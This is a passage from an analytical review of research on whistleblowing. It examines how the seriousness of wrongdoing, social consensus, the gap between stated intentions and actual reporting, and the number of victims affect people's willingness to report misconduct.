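Comparing the two versions gives a different result. The students rated the hidden bills as more serious (5.9) than the inexperienced staff (5.2). Based on the figure of 0.39, they should have been about 0.3 points more willing to call the hotline about the bills, but they were about 0.5 points less willing. The sample was small and the two plans differ in more than their seriousness, so this doesn't prove much by itself. But it would fit with some people being inclined both to call things serious and to say that they would report them. The ratings and the intentions would then rise together even if neither affected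 the other.

The same problem is more severe in Taylor and Curtis's *Whistleblowing in Audit Firms* (2007), which found a much closer relationship. Taylor and Curtis gave 120 auditors from an international accounting firm three cases about a supervisor. In one, the supervisor tells the auditor to sign off a procedure that nobody has completed. In another, the supervisor has a job offer from the client they are auditing and personally takes over checks that a junior would usually do. In the third, the client is a car dealership. The auditor sees the supervisor driving one of its cars, and the supervisor then discourages some of the checks that the firm made in earlier years.

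The auditors rated each violation from 0 to 100 for its seriousness and for their own responsibility to report it. Taylor and Curtis combined the two ratings and called the result moral intensity. Its correlation with how likely the auditors said they were to report was 0.64, which is very high for research of this kind.

Half of this measure is the auditor's sense of responsibility, which is not one of Jones's six components. Anyone who has just said that she would report something is likely to say that it was her responsibility. The auditors also gave their ratings after stating their intentions, so they could have made the two consistent. More importantly, Taylor and Curtis averaged each auditor's answers across the three cases before calculating the correlation, which removed the differences between cases and left only those between auditors. The correlation therefore shows that auditors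 who took misconduct more seriously in general were more willing to report it in general, but not whether any of them would report a grave violation more readily than a slight one.

Taylor and Curtis asked how far up the firm the auditor would take the matter if nobody acted on it, a question most studies leave out. Auditors with higher combined ratings said they would go further. Among these auditors, though, those who felt more committed to their colleagues than to the firm said they would give up sooner. Near and Miceli had described reporting as a sequence that can start again after a failed complaint, but a single question about the likelihood of reporting covers only the first attempt.

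Perceived harm may also affect how people judge a wrong without making them more willing to report it. Sennetti, Shawver and Clements (2015), in *How Does Moral Intensity Impact the Moral Judgments and Whistleblowing Intentions*, presented two cases to 220 professional accountants, most of them certified public accountants. The accountants' judgments of how unethical the conduct was seemed to depend on how much harm they saw in it. Whether they intended to report it seemed to depend more on societal pressure, meaning what they believed other people would think.

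Valentine and Godkin (2018), in *Moral Intensity Perceptions and Employees' Ethical Decision Making and Whistleblowing Intentions*, found instead that seriousness of harm was the component of moral intensity related to whistleblowing intentions, whereas social consensus was related only to earlier steps in ethical reasoning. They also allowed for social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make one look good, so the result is probably not just due to people overstating both their concern about harm and their willingness to report it. Accountants may differ from other employees because, as Sennetti and colleagues point out, their professional codes restrict what they can report and to whom.

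All of these studies are weaker evidence about cause than the flour experiment, even though some of them used professionals and Wise and colleagues used students. Participants who have experience of the work give more realistic answers, but their experience doesn't show whether the seriousness of the case caused those answers.

### Fourteen studies out of fourteen

The review of 217 studies by Nicholls and colleagues looks like the strongest summary of this research. Fourteen of the studies examined how severe the wrongdoing was, and all 14 found that people were more willing to report severe wrongs. The six studies of how often the wrong happened were also unanimous. One study found that people were more willing to report deliberate than accidental wrongdoing, and another found that they were more willing to report wrongs that had gone on for longer.

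Significant results in all 14 studies are a little suspicious, because small studies regularly miss real effects. If the true effect is about as large as the one Wise and colleagues found, an experiment with 128 participants would produce a statistically significant result only about six times in ten. Larger studies would detect it more often, but one would still expect a few of the 14, which vary in size, to miss it.

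Not every result linked seriousness to the intention to report. Nicholls and colleagues counted the study by Schultz and colleagues as positive, which is true of the three countries together but not of the American sample. They did not count a 2001 study by Steven Kaplan and Stacey Whitecotton under severity, although they cited it under responsibility and personal cost. Kaplan and Whitecotton had asked auditors about a supervisor who received a job offer from a client, and the auditors' ratings of seriousness were not significantly related to their intentions to report. Taylor and Curtis cite the same study as support for a link with seriousness, but Kaplan and a co-author later described the result as not significant, which is presumably correct because the study was Kaplan's own.

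The list has gaps in the other direction too, since it omits the experiment by Wise and colleagues. The review covered only peer-reviewed work in English, and journals tend to prefer positive results. It also counted how many studies pointed each way without combining the sizes of the effects, so a strong relationship and a barely detectable one counted equally. The direction of the finding is very likely right, but the unanimity is not evidence that the effect is large.

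The review's seven studies of moral intensity can't be added to the 14 as further evidence about grave issues. Nicholls and colleagues use "moral intensity" to mean the strength of a person's morals, yet they include work by Taylor and Curtis, who measured seriousness and responsibility. The last of the seven studies found a partial link.

A more recent review has not changed much. Cahyaningtyas and Apandi (2026), in *Determinants of Individual Tendencies in Whistleblowing*, examined 75 studies of reporting in the public sector and found that seriousness consistently predicted intentions. For this they cite two studies of accounting students and professional accountants, one of which is also among Nicholls and colleagues' 14, so the reviews agree partly because they share evidence. They do qualify the result for frequent misconduct. Repetition can make a wrong look more serious, but people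 also seem to lose faith in internal reporting and become more inclined to go outside the organisation.

### From saying to doing

The meta-analysis *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) pooled 193 correlations from earlier studies, covering 26 samples and 18,781 people. In some samples, people stated whether they would report wrongdoing, and in others they had actually faced that decision. Characteristics of the wrongdoing, the person and the setting were all more closely related to intentions than to actual whistleblowing.

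Seriousness may matter less when people have to act, but part of the drop in correlation from intentions to actual reporting would occur even if both had exactly the same causes. People usually state intentions on a scale, whereas they either report or don't, and a yes-or-no measure loses information. Suppose that seriousness has a correlation of 0.5 with how inclined people are to report, and that everyone above a certain level of inclination reports. If half of the observers report, the correlation between seriousness and reporting will be about 0.40. If only one in ten reports, it will be about 0.29, even though seriousness affects people's inclination just as much.

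Oelrich raises two other problems with the comparison. The studies that Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran pooled used different designs, and several variables had no data for one of the two groups. The apparent difference between what people say they would do and what they actually do may therefore be partly due to differences between the sets of studies.

Bocchiaro, Van Lange and Zimbardo (2012), in *To defy or not to defy*, gave 149 students a real decision. Under the cover of a writing task, an experimenter made an unethical request, and the students could comply, refuse, or report him to a higher authority. Seventy-seven per cent complied, 14 per cent refused, and only 9.4 per cent (14 students) reported him. When the researchers asked 138 other people what they would do in that situation, 4 per cent expected to comply. None of the personal characteristics the researchers measured clearly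 distinguished the students who reported from those who refused or complied.

These students had no career at the laboratory to protect, so fear of dismissal can't explain why so few of them reported. A direct request from someone in authority seems to have been enough to persuade most of them, and people who only imagine the situation evidently underestimate how hard such a request is to refuse.

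The result is a strong reason not to use stated intentions to predict how many people will report. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of seriousness, because all of the students faced the same request. If 90 per cent of engineers said they would report a lethal boiler and 70 per cent said they would report one that causes headaches, the real figures might be 50 and 30 per cent. The engineers would then be overstating how likely they are to report, but they would be right about how much the danger matters to them. The real figures might also be 12 and 10 per cent, in which case the danger would hardly matter when they actually had to decide. The findings of Bocchiaro and colleagues are compatible with both possibilities.

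Randomising the text does not remove this difficulty. Most people like to think they would speak up, which raises the answers to both versions. But it's more embarrassing to admit that one would keep quiet about lung disease than about a sore throat, so vanity could raise the answers to the serious version more. The experiment would then correctly show that seriousness caused higher answers, but give a wrong estimate of how much it changes behaviour.

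In the 1992 survey of federal employees, observers reported dangers to the public about twice as often as thefts of government property, which gives some reason to think that people also report more serious wrongs more often in real decisions. Unlike participants in a vignette experiment, these employees had jobs to lose, but the wrongs they observed were not randomly assigned.

### A defence of intentions

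Oelrich tried to compare intentions and behaviour in one study. In 2017 he surveyed 1,416 employees of private companies in China, Germany and Russia, and asked whether they had ever suspected a significant economic crime, such as fraud or corruption, at their current company. Almost a fifth had, and they said whether they had reported it. The others imagined discovering such a crime and rated how likely they would be to report it from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). He then asked both groups nearly identical questions about their fears.

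After removing people who had not answered, he had 233 real decisions and 935 imagined ones. He scored a real report as 5 and a real silence as 1. The real decisions averaged 2.70, which means that about 42 per cent of people reported, and the imagined ones averaged 3.35. The gap is in the expected direction but much smaller than the one in the laboratory. The two averages are not quite comparable, however, because people could answer "undecided" only about an imagined crime.

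Oelrich mainly wanted to know whether the same things influence both the intention to report and actual reporting. Fear of retaliation and the absence of company measures, such as a code of conduct, a compliance officer and training, made people less likely to intend to report and less likely to do it. He concluded that studies of intentions identify the right influences but can give the wrong size for them. He explains this with the psychologist Icek Ajzen's theory of planned behaviour, in which intentions and actions differ only when people misjudge how difficult the action will be.

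The size of that misjudgment depends on how one treats less definite answers. In Oelrich's main comparison, each extra point of fear on a five-point scale lowered the score for a real decision by 0.32 and for an imagined one by only 0.08. Part of this difference arises because real decisions could only be scored 1 or 5, which spread the scores more widely. After adjusting for the spread, fear still had about twice as much effect on real decisions. But when Oelrich limited the imagined cases to people who had answered "very likely" or "very unlikely", the difference almost vanished. Each point of fear then multiplied the odds of reporting by 0.67 in real cases and by 0.70 in imagined ones. People with firm intentions seem to allow for fear about as much as people making a real decision, although only 229 of those who imagined a crime remained in that comparison.

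The two groups also consisted of different people. Oelrich found no significant differences between them in characteristics such as age, sex and position, although his table of correlations shows somewhat more women among those who only imagined a crime. Employees who have come across fraud may work at more corrupt companies, where they have better reasons to be afraid.

In Dungan and colleagues' analysis of the 2010 federal survey, by contrast, fear of reprisal was related only to what observers said they would do. One possible reason for the disagreement is that Oelrich asked people to recall how afraid they had been before they decided. Someone who said nothing about a fraud may remember being more frightened than she was, because fear is a better excuse for keeping quiet than indifference.

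His defence of intention data applies to seriousness only by analogy. He asked everyone about a "significant" crime to keep the real and imagined cases similar, so he could not compare minor wrongs with major ones. It is reasonable to expect a strong influence on intentions to have some effect on behaviour, but his finding that effect sizes can be wrong is a reason not to expect an effect of the same size.

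### Readers with nothing to lose

Wise and colleagues acknowledged that Franklin's general manager could not dismiss their students, and that the students didn't have to work out whom to notify because the question referred to "appropriate authorities". The students could only report or do nothing. A real foreman might first speak to the general manager, ask for masks or look for another job.

Readers of a vignette notice the personal cost of reporting, but it is unclear how much it affects their willingness to report. Ayers and Kaplan's students rated the personal cost of telling management at 4.9 out of 7 and that of an anonymous call at 2.6, yet they were about equally willing to do either, at 5.3 and 5.4. They may have doubted that anyone would act on an anonymous call, which would offset its greater safety. Or a hypothetical cost may not discourage people much. If so, seriousness would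 affect answers to a vignette more than it affects reporting in an office, where the personal cost is real.

The students' answers could also understate the effect of serious harm. A student spends a few minutes with one sentence about lung disease, while a foreman at a real mill might hear his colleagues coughing every night and know families who live downwind, so serious harm may move him far more. Nobody can tell from the students' answers whether the greater vividness of the harm or the greater threat to his wages would affect him more.

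The foreman also has to decide for himself how serious the problem is. Wise and colleagues stated as fact that the dust was linked to serious lung disease, and the students who read this rated the consequences as more serious, as intended. In a real mill, the general manager might say that the dust is harmless, and the only study might be ten years old. A foreman with a mortgage would want the manager to be right, and could read the same evidence as the students but conclude that the danger is mild.

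## Which of the six components matter most?

Researchers have linked magnitude of consequences and social consensus most consistently to ethical decisions. Kusyk and Schwartz reviewed 125 papers, in the first review to bring together three decades of research on Jones's idea. They found only moderate links for temporal immediacy, concentration of effect and probability of effect, and a weak one for proximity. But the papers deal with ethical decisions in general, and the findings may not apply to reporting somebody else's wrongdoing, which is an unusual ethical decision.

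### What a count of papers can show

Kusyk and Schwartz sorted the papers by the six components and by Rest's four stages of decision-making, then classified the reported effects for each of the 24 combinations. This is more useful than a single conclusion about moral intensity, because a component might help people notice a problem without making them more likely to act on it.

They describe the overall results as equivocal and challenge the construct on empirical and theoretical grounds. The empirical challenge concerns Jones's predictions that an increase in any component makes an issue more intense and that intensity matters at all four stages. If proximity has little to do with people's decisions, either it does not belong in the construct or researchers have measured it badly.

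Counting results does not help decide between those explanations. Suppose that magnitude and concentration are equally important, each with a true correlation of 0.3 with people's judgments, but that questionnaires measure magnitude well and concentration badly. Random error in the answers weakens a correlation, so researchers might observe 0.27 for magnitude and 0.16 for concentration. In studies of 150 participants, they would find a statistically significant link for magnitude about nine times in ten, but for concentration only about half the time. A reviewer counting these results would call the link for magnitude consistent and the link for concentration moderate.

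Researchers also vary some components more convincingly than others. In Morris and McDonald's bookshop case, a student customer represented high concentration and a state agency represented low concentration, but those customers differ in many ways besides the number of people who bear the loss. Each component also appeared in only one of the three cases, so any effect of concentration had to show up in a story about a late book, while magnitude and social consensus appeared in a story about a bribe.

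The students' own ratings of the components, taken together, were related to their judgments, and their ratings of social consensus and magnitude mattered more than the rest. Morris and McDonald had predicted this from the only two earlier explicit tests of moral intensity. In 1992, Jones and Huber tested five components and found a separate effect only for social consensus, and in 1993 James Weber tested magnitude alone. The same two components have therefore stood out since the earliest studies, which is some reason to trust the ranking, although Weber's study could not have identified any other component.

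### Six components or three?

A component can only be ranked if people's answers about it differ from their answers about the others. *An Analysis of the Factor Structure of the Multidimensional Ethics Scale* (2002), a Virginia Tech dissertation, examined this with factor analysis and found three groups of answers instead of six. Two of the questionnaire's 12 items were meant to measure concentration of effect, but they were dropped because they did not capture what Jones meant by it. The items on magnitude, probability and immediacy formed one group, since called "probable magnitude of consequences". Proximity and social consensus each formed a separate group.

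| Component | Link with ethical decisions, according to Kusyk and Schwartz | Group in the factor analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude of consequences | Consistent | Probable magnitude of consequences |
| Probability of effect | Moderate | Probable magnitude of consequences |
| Temporal immediacy | Moderate | Probable magnitude of consequences |
| Social consensus | Consistent | Social consensus |
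| Proximity | Weak | Proximity |
| Concentration of effect | Moderate | None, as its items did not work |

It makes sense that the first three would go together. If somebody asks the engineer how bad a leak would be, how likely it is and how soon it might happen, she may answer all three questions with her general sense of how dangerous the boiler is. Jones himself multiplied magnitude by probability to get an act's expected consequences.

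But features that people rate alike can still be distinct, just as height and weight are distinct even though tall people tend to be heavier. The grouping may partly reflect the cases that participants read, if the worst harms in them were also the most likely and the soonest to occur. A reader could easily separate severity from likelihood in a case where a seal cracks in only one boiler in 50,000 but kills the household when it does.

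The overlap makes it hard to tell which component accounts for people's judgments. Suppose their judgments correlate at 0.45 with their ratings of magnitude and at 0.40 with their ratings of probability, and the two sets of ratings correlate at 0.8 with each other. A statistical model that includes both will give magnitude a weight of 0.36 and probability a weight of only 0.11. In a sample of 150, magnitude will usually be significant and probability usually won't, even though their correlations with judgment are nearly equal. Some of the gap between "consistent" and "moderate" in the table could have arisen this way.

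It is safer to say that the expected size of the harm matters than that magnitude matters more than probability. Experiments that vary probability and delay separately are better evidence on those two components. Moores and colleagues avoid the problem by using a single score for moral intensity. Other researchers use more than one component but fewer than six. *To blow or not to blow the whistle*, based on an online survey of 533 people with an average of about eight years' work experience, uses two components, potential harm and social pressure.

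### When people respond to a feature but don't rate it higher

The Virginia Tech dissertation also compared the actual features of an issue with people's perceptions of them. Participants judged what somebody had done in 18 scenarios, which came in high- and low-intensity versions. When the same people judged both versions, they condemned the act more in the high-intensity one. Yet their ratings of the components did not significantly predict their judgments.

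Average ratings for two of the three groups of components did not differ significantly between the two versions. When a separate set of people read each version, ratings for all three groups differed. In that comparison, probable magnitude and social consensus were related to how unethical people thought the act was, but proximity was not.

The dissertation offers three possible reasons for the failure. Readers who could compare the versions directly may have given ratings that never reached the level at which intensity matters. Judging two versions of one scenario may have taken more mental effort. These participants also answered online instead of on paper in a room, which may have made their answers less precise. The online format seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, since they gave their ethical judgments online too, and those judgments did differ between the versions.

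Studies that rely only on ratings may underestimate how much the issue matters if people can respond to more serious facts without rating the components of moral intensity any higher. For example, an engineer might be shaken by a sheet of test results and still give the same ratings as a colleague who read a less serious one.

The participants' intentions were more closely related to their ethical judgments than to their ratings of intensity. One would expect this if the components mainly help people decide whether something is wrong and have less influence on what they do next.

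Pooled results from more than 30 years of studies link people's own unethical choices to features of the issue, as well as to their character and their organisation. But reporting a wrong is much harder than refraining from one. A manager who thinks dumping solvents would do too much harm can simply decide not to. A witness who reports the dumping usually has to act against someone she works with, and may suffer for it. So a component could be strong enough to stop the manager but too weak to get the witness to report.

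### Agreement that something is wrong

Social consensus has a good record in these studies, but the way researchers measure it may exaggerate its influence. Morris and McDonald asked their students whether "most people would agree that the current practice is wrong" and what the company in the case should do. A student who thinks the company should not pay the bribe will tend to assume most people think so too, because people commonly overestimate how many others share their opinions. The two answers would then agree even if other people's views had no influence on the student.

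Magnitude is less open to this objection, because Wise and colleagues varied the harm themselves in their flour dust experiment. There is also some evidence that consensus has a separate effect. Both consensus and the seriousness of the consequences have influenced what people judged to be right and what they intended to do, and the effects did not depend noticeably on how attached people were to rules or how readily they denied responsibility. *Moral intensity and ethical decision-making*, a survey of accounting and business students' responses to four scenarios, also singles out social consensus.

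"Most people" could refer to the public, the trade or the six colleagues in the engineer's office. If the public would be horrified by the missing test but her colleagues regard old test sheets as clutter, the question has no single answer. She can use the public's view to predict whether a regulator or a newspaper would take an interest, and her colleagues' view to predict how they would treat her after she reported it.

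Studies of whistleblowing often measure pressure, meaning what others expect the observer to do about a wrongful act, instead of agreement about the act itself. This difference may be one reason Sennetti and colleagues linked reporting intentions to societal pressure while Valentine and Godkin did not link them to consensus. An accountant who expects her profession to condemn her for staying silent is under pressure, even if accountants disagree about how bad the original entry was.

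In *The role of moral intensity and fairness perception in judgments of ethicality*, Singer (1996) found that managers and members of the general public gave similar ratings of moral intensity but differed in how they arrived at ethical judgments. An employee may therefore be wrong to expect her manager to be alarmed just because he has the same facts.

The importance of social consensus may also vary between countries. Craft and Shannon reviewed 85 articles in *An examination of the 2012–2022 empirical ethical decision‐making literature* and left it to future research whether the models of Jones and Rest are inherently Western. The question matters especially for social consensus, as Jones's example of bribery in Texas and Mexico suggests. An employee of a multinational company may belong to two groups with firm but conflicting views.

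A law can settle some of these disagreements. If the law requires the leak test, the engineer only has to show that the manager hid the result, not that the test was important. The law may also name an authority that has to receive her report. If the danger is new and no rule covers it, she has to make the whole argument herself, and experts may disagree with her, as they do with each other about the dangers of AI.

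### What managers think it right to report

In an experiment in Norway, Marit Skivenes and Sissel Trygstad tested whether the type of misconduct affects how acceptable other people find a report of it (*Is the Type of Misconduct Decisive for the Perceived Legitimacy of Whistleblowing?*, 2013). They expected managers to be less willing to accept reports of harassment than reports of corruption. They regarded corruption as an objective wrong, and so easier to prove, and harassment as more subjective. In their earlier research, Norwegian employees who reported problems such as harassment or poor management had faced harsher retaliation than other whistleblowers.

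They sent a survey to 5,220 managers in 107 Norwegian municipalities, and about 38 per cent replied. Half of the managers read a story about the head of a technical department who harasses a subordinate. A colleague raises the matter, and others discuss it with him in person and at a management meeting, but they hush it up and the harassment continues. The colleague then goes to the Labour Inspection Authority. The other half read the same story, except that the wrongdoing is bribery and the colleague reports it to the national authority for economic crime.

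Skivenes and Trygstad were surprised to find that 82 per cent of managers thought it acceptable to report the corruption outside the organisation, and 80 per cent thought the same of the harassment. They concluded that the distinction between subjective and objective wrongs disappears when the wrong is serious enough, and they counted both of these as serious enough because Norwegian law forbids them. They also thought it important that the colleague had first tried to solve the problem internally.

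The managers' views of the two cases differed somewhat more than those two figures suggest. Fifteen per cent called the report of harassment unacceptable and 5 per cent were unsure, compared with 7 per cent and 11 per cent for the report of corruption. Among those who gave a definite answer, 92 per cent accepted the report of corruption and 84 per cent the report of harassment. Someone who reported harassment would therefore have about as many supporters as someone who reported corruption, but about twice as many opponents.

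Opposition was greatest among senior managers and chief municipal officers, the people who would decide what happens to the employee. Of this group, 86 per cent accepted the report of corruption and only 65 per cent the report of harassment. Skivenes and Trygstad suggest that senior managers may take a report of harassment as criticism of their own leadership, since Norwegian employers have a legal duty to provide a good working environment. This is plausible, but they had not predicted the result. Only about 80 senior managers read each version, and the researchers had also looked for differences by sex, age, education, seniority, number of subordinates and size of municipality. With that many comparisons, one large gap is more likely to appear by chance.

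The experiment is weaker evidence about illegality, because both wrongs were illegal. The researchers would have needed a third version, in which the manager did something harmful but lawful, to find out whether the law made the difference. The story also stated as fact that he harassed his subordinate, which removed the doubt that makes real harassment cases contentious. Managers might readily accept a report of proven harassment and still disagree about whether a particular remark was harassment.

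Colleagues can also agree that an act was wrong but disagree about reporting it. Skivenes and Trygstad mention earlier Norwegian research in which employees gave little support to going straight to a supervisory authority, and municipal managers viewed external reporting much more negatively than union officials and safety delegates did. In their own experiment, most managers accepted an external report after an internal one had failed. So colleagues may care as much about whether an employee reported internally first as about what she reported.

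### When colleagues accept a practice

People's own accounts of ethical problems at work suggest that Jones's model is too simple in assuming that the organisation does not affect the intensity of the issue itself. In some workplaces, the setting seems to change how intense an issue feels. An engineer may see a missing test result as an emergency if her firm stops production after every failed test, but as routine if it loses test sheets every week.

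This complicates the idea that intensity belongs to the issue. One defence of Jones is that the leak is equally dangerous at both firms and only the engineers' perceptions differ. That works for magnitude and probability, but less well for social consensus, because colleagues' agreement is part of the organisation. If everybody in a department treats a practice as normal, consensus that it is wrong really is lower there.

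Rodney Smith (2013), in *Whistleblowing and Hierarchical Bureaucracy*, describes how different kinds of organisation might produce this effect. He builds on Kim Loyens, who applied a theory by the anthropologist Mary Douglas to whistleblowing. In a close group of equals, such as a hospital team, shared standards give members a strong reason to report anyone who breaks them. But if the group has come to accept an unethical act, the same standards can keep members from seeing it as wrong. In an organisation that leaves ethics to each individual, people may listen to a complaint, but the accused can answer that he acted on his own principles, and nobody has the authority to settle the matter. A hierarchy at least has written rules that an employee can point to, although the rules may have gaps and managers may abuse their power.

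Smith's argument is theoretical, and he calls for empirical research to identify the strengths and weaknesses of each type. Still, the argument suggests that an observer's rating of how serious a wrong is may partly reflect her workplace. Two engineers with identical test sheets, the same values and an equal understanding of the danger could give ratings of 3 and 6 because their colleagues talk about such things differently.

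Researchers have paid relatively little attention to this. Two decades after Jones's complaint, they were still mostly studying differences between people. Craft and Shannon counted 624 uses of individual factors and 62 of organisational ones in the articles they reviewed.

### Nearness and the features that Jones left out

The weak result for proximity should be applied to whistleblowing with care. In Cassematis and Wortley's Australian research, personal harm strongly predicted reporting, and proximity is greatest when the observer is also the victim. Victims also have a private interest in complaining, so this is not a clean test of proximity, but it is a reason not to dismiss proximity on the basis of studies in which students read about pollution in a distant town.

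Jones defined proximity as closeness to the victims, but an observer at work may also be close to the wrongdoer. If the engineer is friends with the manager who hid the leak test, she may be less willing to report him, despite her concern for the households. This kind of loyalty was associated with less reporting among the federal employees Dungan and colleagues studied, and a study that measures only closeness to the victims would miss it.

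Other features that matter for reporting are not among Jones's six components. Skivenes and Trygstad list six dimensions along which people assess misconduct: whether it is subjective or objective, whether it concerns values or facts, whether it is intentional, how often it happens, whether it is of public interest, and whether it affects vulnerable people. Only some of these overlap with Jones's components. Their list is closer to Denis Collins's, which also included intention and repetition.

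There is evidence for at least one of these additions, repetition, which Nicholls and colleagues and Dungan and colleagues both linked to reporting. Repetition increases the total harm, so it partly overlaps with magnitude, but it also makes an innocent explanation less likely. One missing test sheet could be a filing error, but five missing sheets from the same manager would be hard to explain that way, even if none of the boilers had yet leaked.

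The kind of harm may matter as well as the amount. Morris and McDonald note Collins's finding that the law ranks physical harm as the most serious, followed by economic and then psychological harm. Jones's magnitude of consequences combines all of these into one total, with no rule for weighing a broken leg against lost money or humiliation. When employees report dangers to health more often than large financial losses, they may be using a ranking like the law's, which a questionnaire that measures only the amount of harm would not reveal.

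## Does concern keep growing when a harm is vast and spread over strangers?

Concern about a harm tends to grow far more slowly than the number of people who suffer it. In a few experiments, people even judged a wrong more leniently when it had more victims. Both results fit poorly with Jones's theory, in which more total harm makes an issue more intense, although the theory is unclear about harms that fall on a great many people.

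Suppose a bank secretly overcharges its customers by a total of £10 million. If ten people pay, each loses £1 million, and some will lose their homes. If ten million people pay, each loses £1 and hardly anyone notices. The magnitude of consequences is £10 million in both versions, but the effect is a million times more concentrated in the first, so Jones would expect people to find it more serious. They would have good reason to, because losing £1 million does more than a million times as much damage to a person's life as losing £1, so the first version probably does more harm in total.

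Suppose every victim loses £1,000, however many victims there are. Ten victims lose £10,000 between them, and ten million lose £10 billion. Magnitude has grown a million times, but it's hard to say what has happened to concentration. AccountingTools' *Moral intensity definition* defines concentration for harms of equal total size, where it falls as more people share the harm, but here the total grows with the number of victims. If concentration means the loss per victim, it has stayed at £1,000, and the issue should become more intense as victims are added. If it means one divided by the number of victims, it has fallen a million times. Multiplying magnitude by concentration would then give the same result for any number of victims (N × £1,000 × 1/N = £1,000), so adding victims would not make the issue more intense.

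Jones didn't say how the components combine, so we can't tell from the arithmetic which reading is right. But he presumably expected people to take an injury to 1,000 people more seriously than the same injury to 10.

### Concern that hardly grows

Scope insensitivity is the tendency for concern to grow much more slowly than the number of people harmed. In the best-known example, from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups of people how much they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. People offered an average of about $80 when told that 2,000 birds died each year, $78 when told 20,000, and $88 when told 200,000.

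The psychologist Paul Slovic thinks such answers come from a loss of feeling he calls "psychic numbing". On his account, people respond to suffering they can picture, and they cannot picture 200,000 of anything. The numbing may begin with as few as two victims. *A Sorrow Shared Is a Sorrow Halved* (Konis, Haran and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment by Daniel Västfjäll, Ellen Peters and Slovic in which some people could give money to one starving child, others to a different child, and a third group to both. People felt less and gave less when there were two children.

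Concern that grows too slowly is different from concern that shrinks. If an observer's concern rose with the square root of the number of victims, ten million victims would trouble her 1,000 times as much as ten. That is far less than a million times as much, but it would still give her a strong reason to treat the larger harm as worse. If her concern were flat, the number of victims would not affect it. A wrongdoer would benefit from having harmed more people only if her concern fell as the number rose.

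Much of the evidence for shrinking concern comes from research on the identifiable victim effect, the greater sympathy people show for a particular person than for an anonymous group, but the effect has not held up well. In a classic 2007 study by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic, people gave more to a named, hungry girl than to a cause described with statistics about millions of hungry people. When Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley pooled 41 results in 2016, they found an average correlation of only 0.05. Maximilian Maier and colleagues later reanalysed those results and found signs that journals had favoured positive ones. They also repeated parts of the 2007 study with about 1,000 people and found no effect. Their participants, who made hypothetical donations, did not favour the single victim and seemed to ignore the number of victims.

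The evidence therefore gives more support to the idea that concern stays flat as the number of victims grows than to the idea that it shrinks. Even flat concern is a problem when nobody can name the victims, as in the Volkswagen emissions fraud, which became public in 2015. The company fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised an official test and reduced the exhaust fumes only during the test. On the road, the cars gave off much more nitrogen oxide, which slightly raised the risk of illness for everyone who breathed the air. Researchers can estimate how many people such pollution kills, but no doctor can identify a particular patient who would have lived without the fraud.

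The case illustrates harm to statistical victims, but it can't show whether the victims' anonymity makes insiders less likely to report. Engineers who knew about the software also had superiors to worry about and colleagues who were involved. To separate these influences, a researcher would need a similar fraud whose victims the engineers could name.

### More victims and milder judgments

Loran Nordgren and Mary-Hunter McDonnell studied crimes instead of charity and found that concern could shrink as the number of victims grew. Sixty people read about a financial adviser who had defrauded his clients. According to Cognition and Culture's *The scope-severity paradox*, a blog post about the research, people judged the fraud significantly less serious and recommended a shorter prison sentence when it had 30 victims than when it had three. When asked to describe one of the victims, those who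 had read about three victims listed about three more traits, which suggests they pictured the person more vividly.

In another experiment, a company sold tainted food that made people ill. Some readers got only a basic description of the victims, and they punished the company less when it had harmed more customers. Others also saw a photograph of one victim with her name and occupation. These readers did not punish the company less for harming more customers, but they did not punish it more either.

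The participants also imagined working for the food company and said whether they would blow the whistle. They were less inclined to when there were more victims, according to Kellogg School of Management's *The ‘scope-severity paradox’* (2010), a summary by Nordgren's university. This is the most relevant result for whistleblowing, because most research on numbers of victims measures donations or judgments of a crime. A donor who cares less can give less, but an employee either reports or doesn't, and may lose her job by reporting. However, the participants were only stating an intention.

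Nordgren and McDonnell also examined more than 130 American court cases from 2000 to 2009 over negligent exposure to asbestos, lead paint or toxic mould. Juries awarded lower damages in cases with more victims. These real verdicts are a useful addition to the experiments, but the number of victims was not randomly assigned. A suit with 40 plaintiffs may include many people with mild symptoms, whereas someone who sues alone over asbestos may be dying.

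The fraud experiment divided only 60 people between two versions, so it had about a 50% chance of detecting a moderate effect of half a standard deviation. Small studies that find an effect tend to exaggerate it, so the true effect is probably weaker than the published one.

Konis and colleagues found a similar pattern with different cases. In one of their experiments, 127 people read about a dentist who goes on a fishing trip and postpones the appointments of one, three or ten patients in pain. Participants stated the minimum compensation each patient should get and how strongly they supported suspending the dentist's licence and suing him.

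| Patients | Compensation per patient | Implied total | Support for sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,562 | $2,562 | 5.7 |
| 3 | $981 | $2,943 | 3.2 |
| 10 | $1,444 | $14,444 | 4.2 |

Support for sanctions was lower when the dentist had harmed several patients, as Nordgren and McDonnell would have predicted. But it did not keep falling, and was slightly higher for ten patients than for three, although that difference could easily be due to chance. The implied total compensation rose with the number of patients, so participants apparently thought the dentist had done more damage when he harmed ten people, even though they estimated that each one had suffered less.

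Konis and colleagues saw another possible reason for the result. A dentist with one patient waiting could have treated her and still gone fishing, so abandoning her seems more callous than rescheduling ten people. They ran a second experiment in which a financial adviser leaves work early without acting on a warning to sell. Each client loses $2,500 the next morning, and the adviser could have prevented the losses equally easily however many clients there were. The 91 participants rated the harm to each client, the breach of trust and the adviser's guilt. Their ratings averaged 6.3 out of 10 for one client and 5.6 for five.

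A drop from 6.3 to 5.6 is much too small to cancel out four extra victims. If we multiply the ratings by the number of clients, five clients have suffered more than four times as much as one. Participants never rated the group as a whole, so we don't know whether they would have added up the harm this way. An engineer could think each household a little less badly off because many others had the same boiler, and still think the whole problem much worse than if only one household had it.

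In all of these experiments, each person read only one version, so nobody could compare a large harm with a small one. Rottman and Young (2019) had 426 adults judge pairs of wrongs that differed in how much the wrongdoer had done. The amount affected people's condemnation of harmful acts more than their condemnation of impure or disgusting ones. So people can respond to the size of a harm when they have something to compare it with. An observer at work usually sees one case, as the readers of a single version do, although a safety inspector who sees dozens of faults a year can compare them.

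### When the same problem is everywhere

Learning that a problem is common can make each instance seem less dangerous. Lauren Eskreis-Winkler and colleagues call this the "big problem paradox" in *The bigger the problem the littler* (2025), which tested it in 15 studies with 2,636 people. In one study, more than 300 residents of Chicago rated how likely a local problem, such as a building that had violated a safety code, was to cause harm. They lowered their ratings after learning how common the problem was (for instance, that inspectors had cited more than 10,000 buildings).

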